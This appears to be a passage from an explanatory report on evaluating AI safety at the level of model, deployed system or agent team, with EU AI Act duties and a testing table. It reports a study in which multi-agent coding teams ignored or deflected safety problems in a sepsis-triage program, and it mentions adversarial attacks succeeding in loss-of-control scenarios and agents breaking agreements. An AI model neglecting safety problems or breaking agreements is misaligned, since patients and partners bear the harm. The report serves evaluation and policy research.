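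The instructions changed the scaffold but not the model's weights. OpenAI offers the same models in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through its API. A company that builds its own agent on the API would have to write similar instructions and check that they work in its scaffold. Someone choosing Codex needs the omission rate with the instructions, while a company building on the API also needs the rate without them. A developer that published only the lower rate would mislead API customers about the model, while publishing only the higher rate would make its own product look worse than it is.

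Sometimes even a complete system is too small a unit to evaluate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

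No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Staying within the budget would mean treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half of the sepsis cases.

With three of the five models, teams caught far fewer cases than single agents. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos teams therefore caught at most about 41% of cases on average. On another task, Mythos had the smallest difference of all the models, so neither testing the single agent nor testing the team on one task could predict how the team would do on another.

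Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part of the program. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked well for three models and unevenly for the other two. Teams reliably matched single agents only when they had both a safety lead and a written safety specification.

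Mentioning safety in the prompt does not fully explain this result, because the comparison included a single agent whose prompt also made it responsible for safety. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams to be less safe, and all five models came from Anthropic, so the results do not show how often teams have this problem. But because the failure depended on how the agents divided the work, a company could test each of its nine agents separately and still miss it.

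The agents in this experiment shared a goal and a manager. When agents from different companies trade with each other, nobody can appoint a safety lead for all of them. A regulator worried about collusion or a breakdown of trust in such a market would have to study the agents together.

### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also distinguishes models from systems. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface.

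Some duties fall on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. These providers must document how they tested the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find.

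Other duties fall on the provider of a finished system and depend mainly on the system's purpose. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of one will have to manage its risks, test it for its intended purpose and design it so that people can oversee it. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider under these rules, even if another company trained the model. For example, a system that helps arbitrators apply the law to the facts of a dispute can count as high-risk, while one that negotiates the price of a sofa normally does not.

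The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the duties for models. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, but developers who sign it agree to consider the software that others can be expected to build the model into. They agree to evaluate the model in a way that matches its expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools, taking into account the products planned for it and the known uses of similar models. They also agree to match the methods people could use to misuse it.

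The code therefore makes tests of systems part of the evidence about a model. It also lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, so its scope includes strategic dispositions. But it does not require developers to test any particular number of scaffolds, and a developer could test one that closely matches one expected use and learn little about others.

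Bisconti and colleagues based some of their scenarios on the Act's high-risk uses and others on the code's categories of systemic risk. In the scenarios about loss of control, one of the code's categories, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time on average and at least 70% of the time against each of the nine models. These figures are worrying, but they come from the minimal scaffold. A provider would need results from other scaffolds to know how well the figures apply to its model in use.

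### Testing both

The model's developer and the company that builds a product with it can each run one of the two kinds of test. The developer tests the model in a range of scaffolds and publishes the results for each, and the features that changed its behaviour most. The product company tests the scaffold it will deploy, with realistic tasks and partners, and compares the result with the developer's range. A result far outside that range suggests an unusual interaction or a mistake in the test. As Liu and Han recommend, the company should also repeat the test without changes, so that it does not mistake chance for an effect of its scaffold.

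Both companies need to know that their tests can detect bad behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking this with models deliberately trained to have the trait being tested for. For a cooperation test, researchers could train a model to exploit partners who keep cooperating, then test it in every scaffold. If the test misses the exploitation in some scaffolds, a good result for another model in those scaffolds is only weak evidence that it doesn't exploit its partners.

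Having both kinds of result also helps investigators find the cause when something goes wrong. Suppose a company's agent breaks its agreements in 30% of test negotiations. Investigators could test other models in the same scaffold and the same model in other scaffolds. The scaffold is the more likely cause if other models break agreements about as often in it, while the model is more likely if it keeps breaking them at a similar rate in most scaffolds. If changing either one alone reduces the rate to 3%, the problem comes from the combination, and assigning a percentage of it to each part would be misleading.

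Knowing what caused the behaviour does not settle who is responsible for it. A developer may have warned its customers about the behaviour, or a product company may have removed an instruction that prevented it. The investigators therefore also have to find out what each company knew and what it could have changed.

The table shows which unit suits each decision, and what to test.

| Decision | Unit | What to test |
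|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | System | The scaffold on sale, with the buyer's own tasks and likely partners |
| Releasing weights or API access | Model | Many scaffolds, including some without the developer's own instructions and some designed to bring out bad behaviour |
| Assigning responsibility for harm | System, then its parts | The system as it ran, the same scaffold with other models, and the same model in other scaffolds |
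| Comparing training methods | Model | The versions before and after training, in the same set of chat and agent scaffolds |
| Deploying agents that work together | Team | The whole team with its roles and channels, compared with a single agent on the same task |
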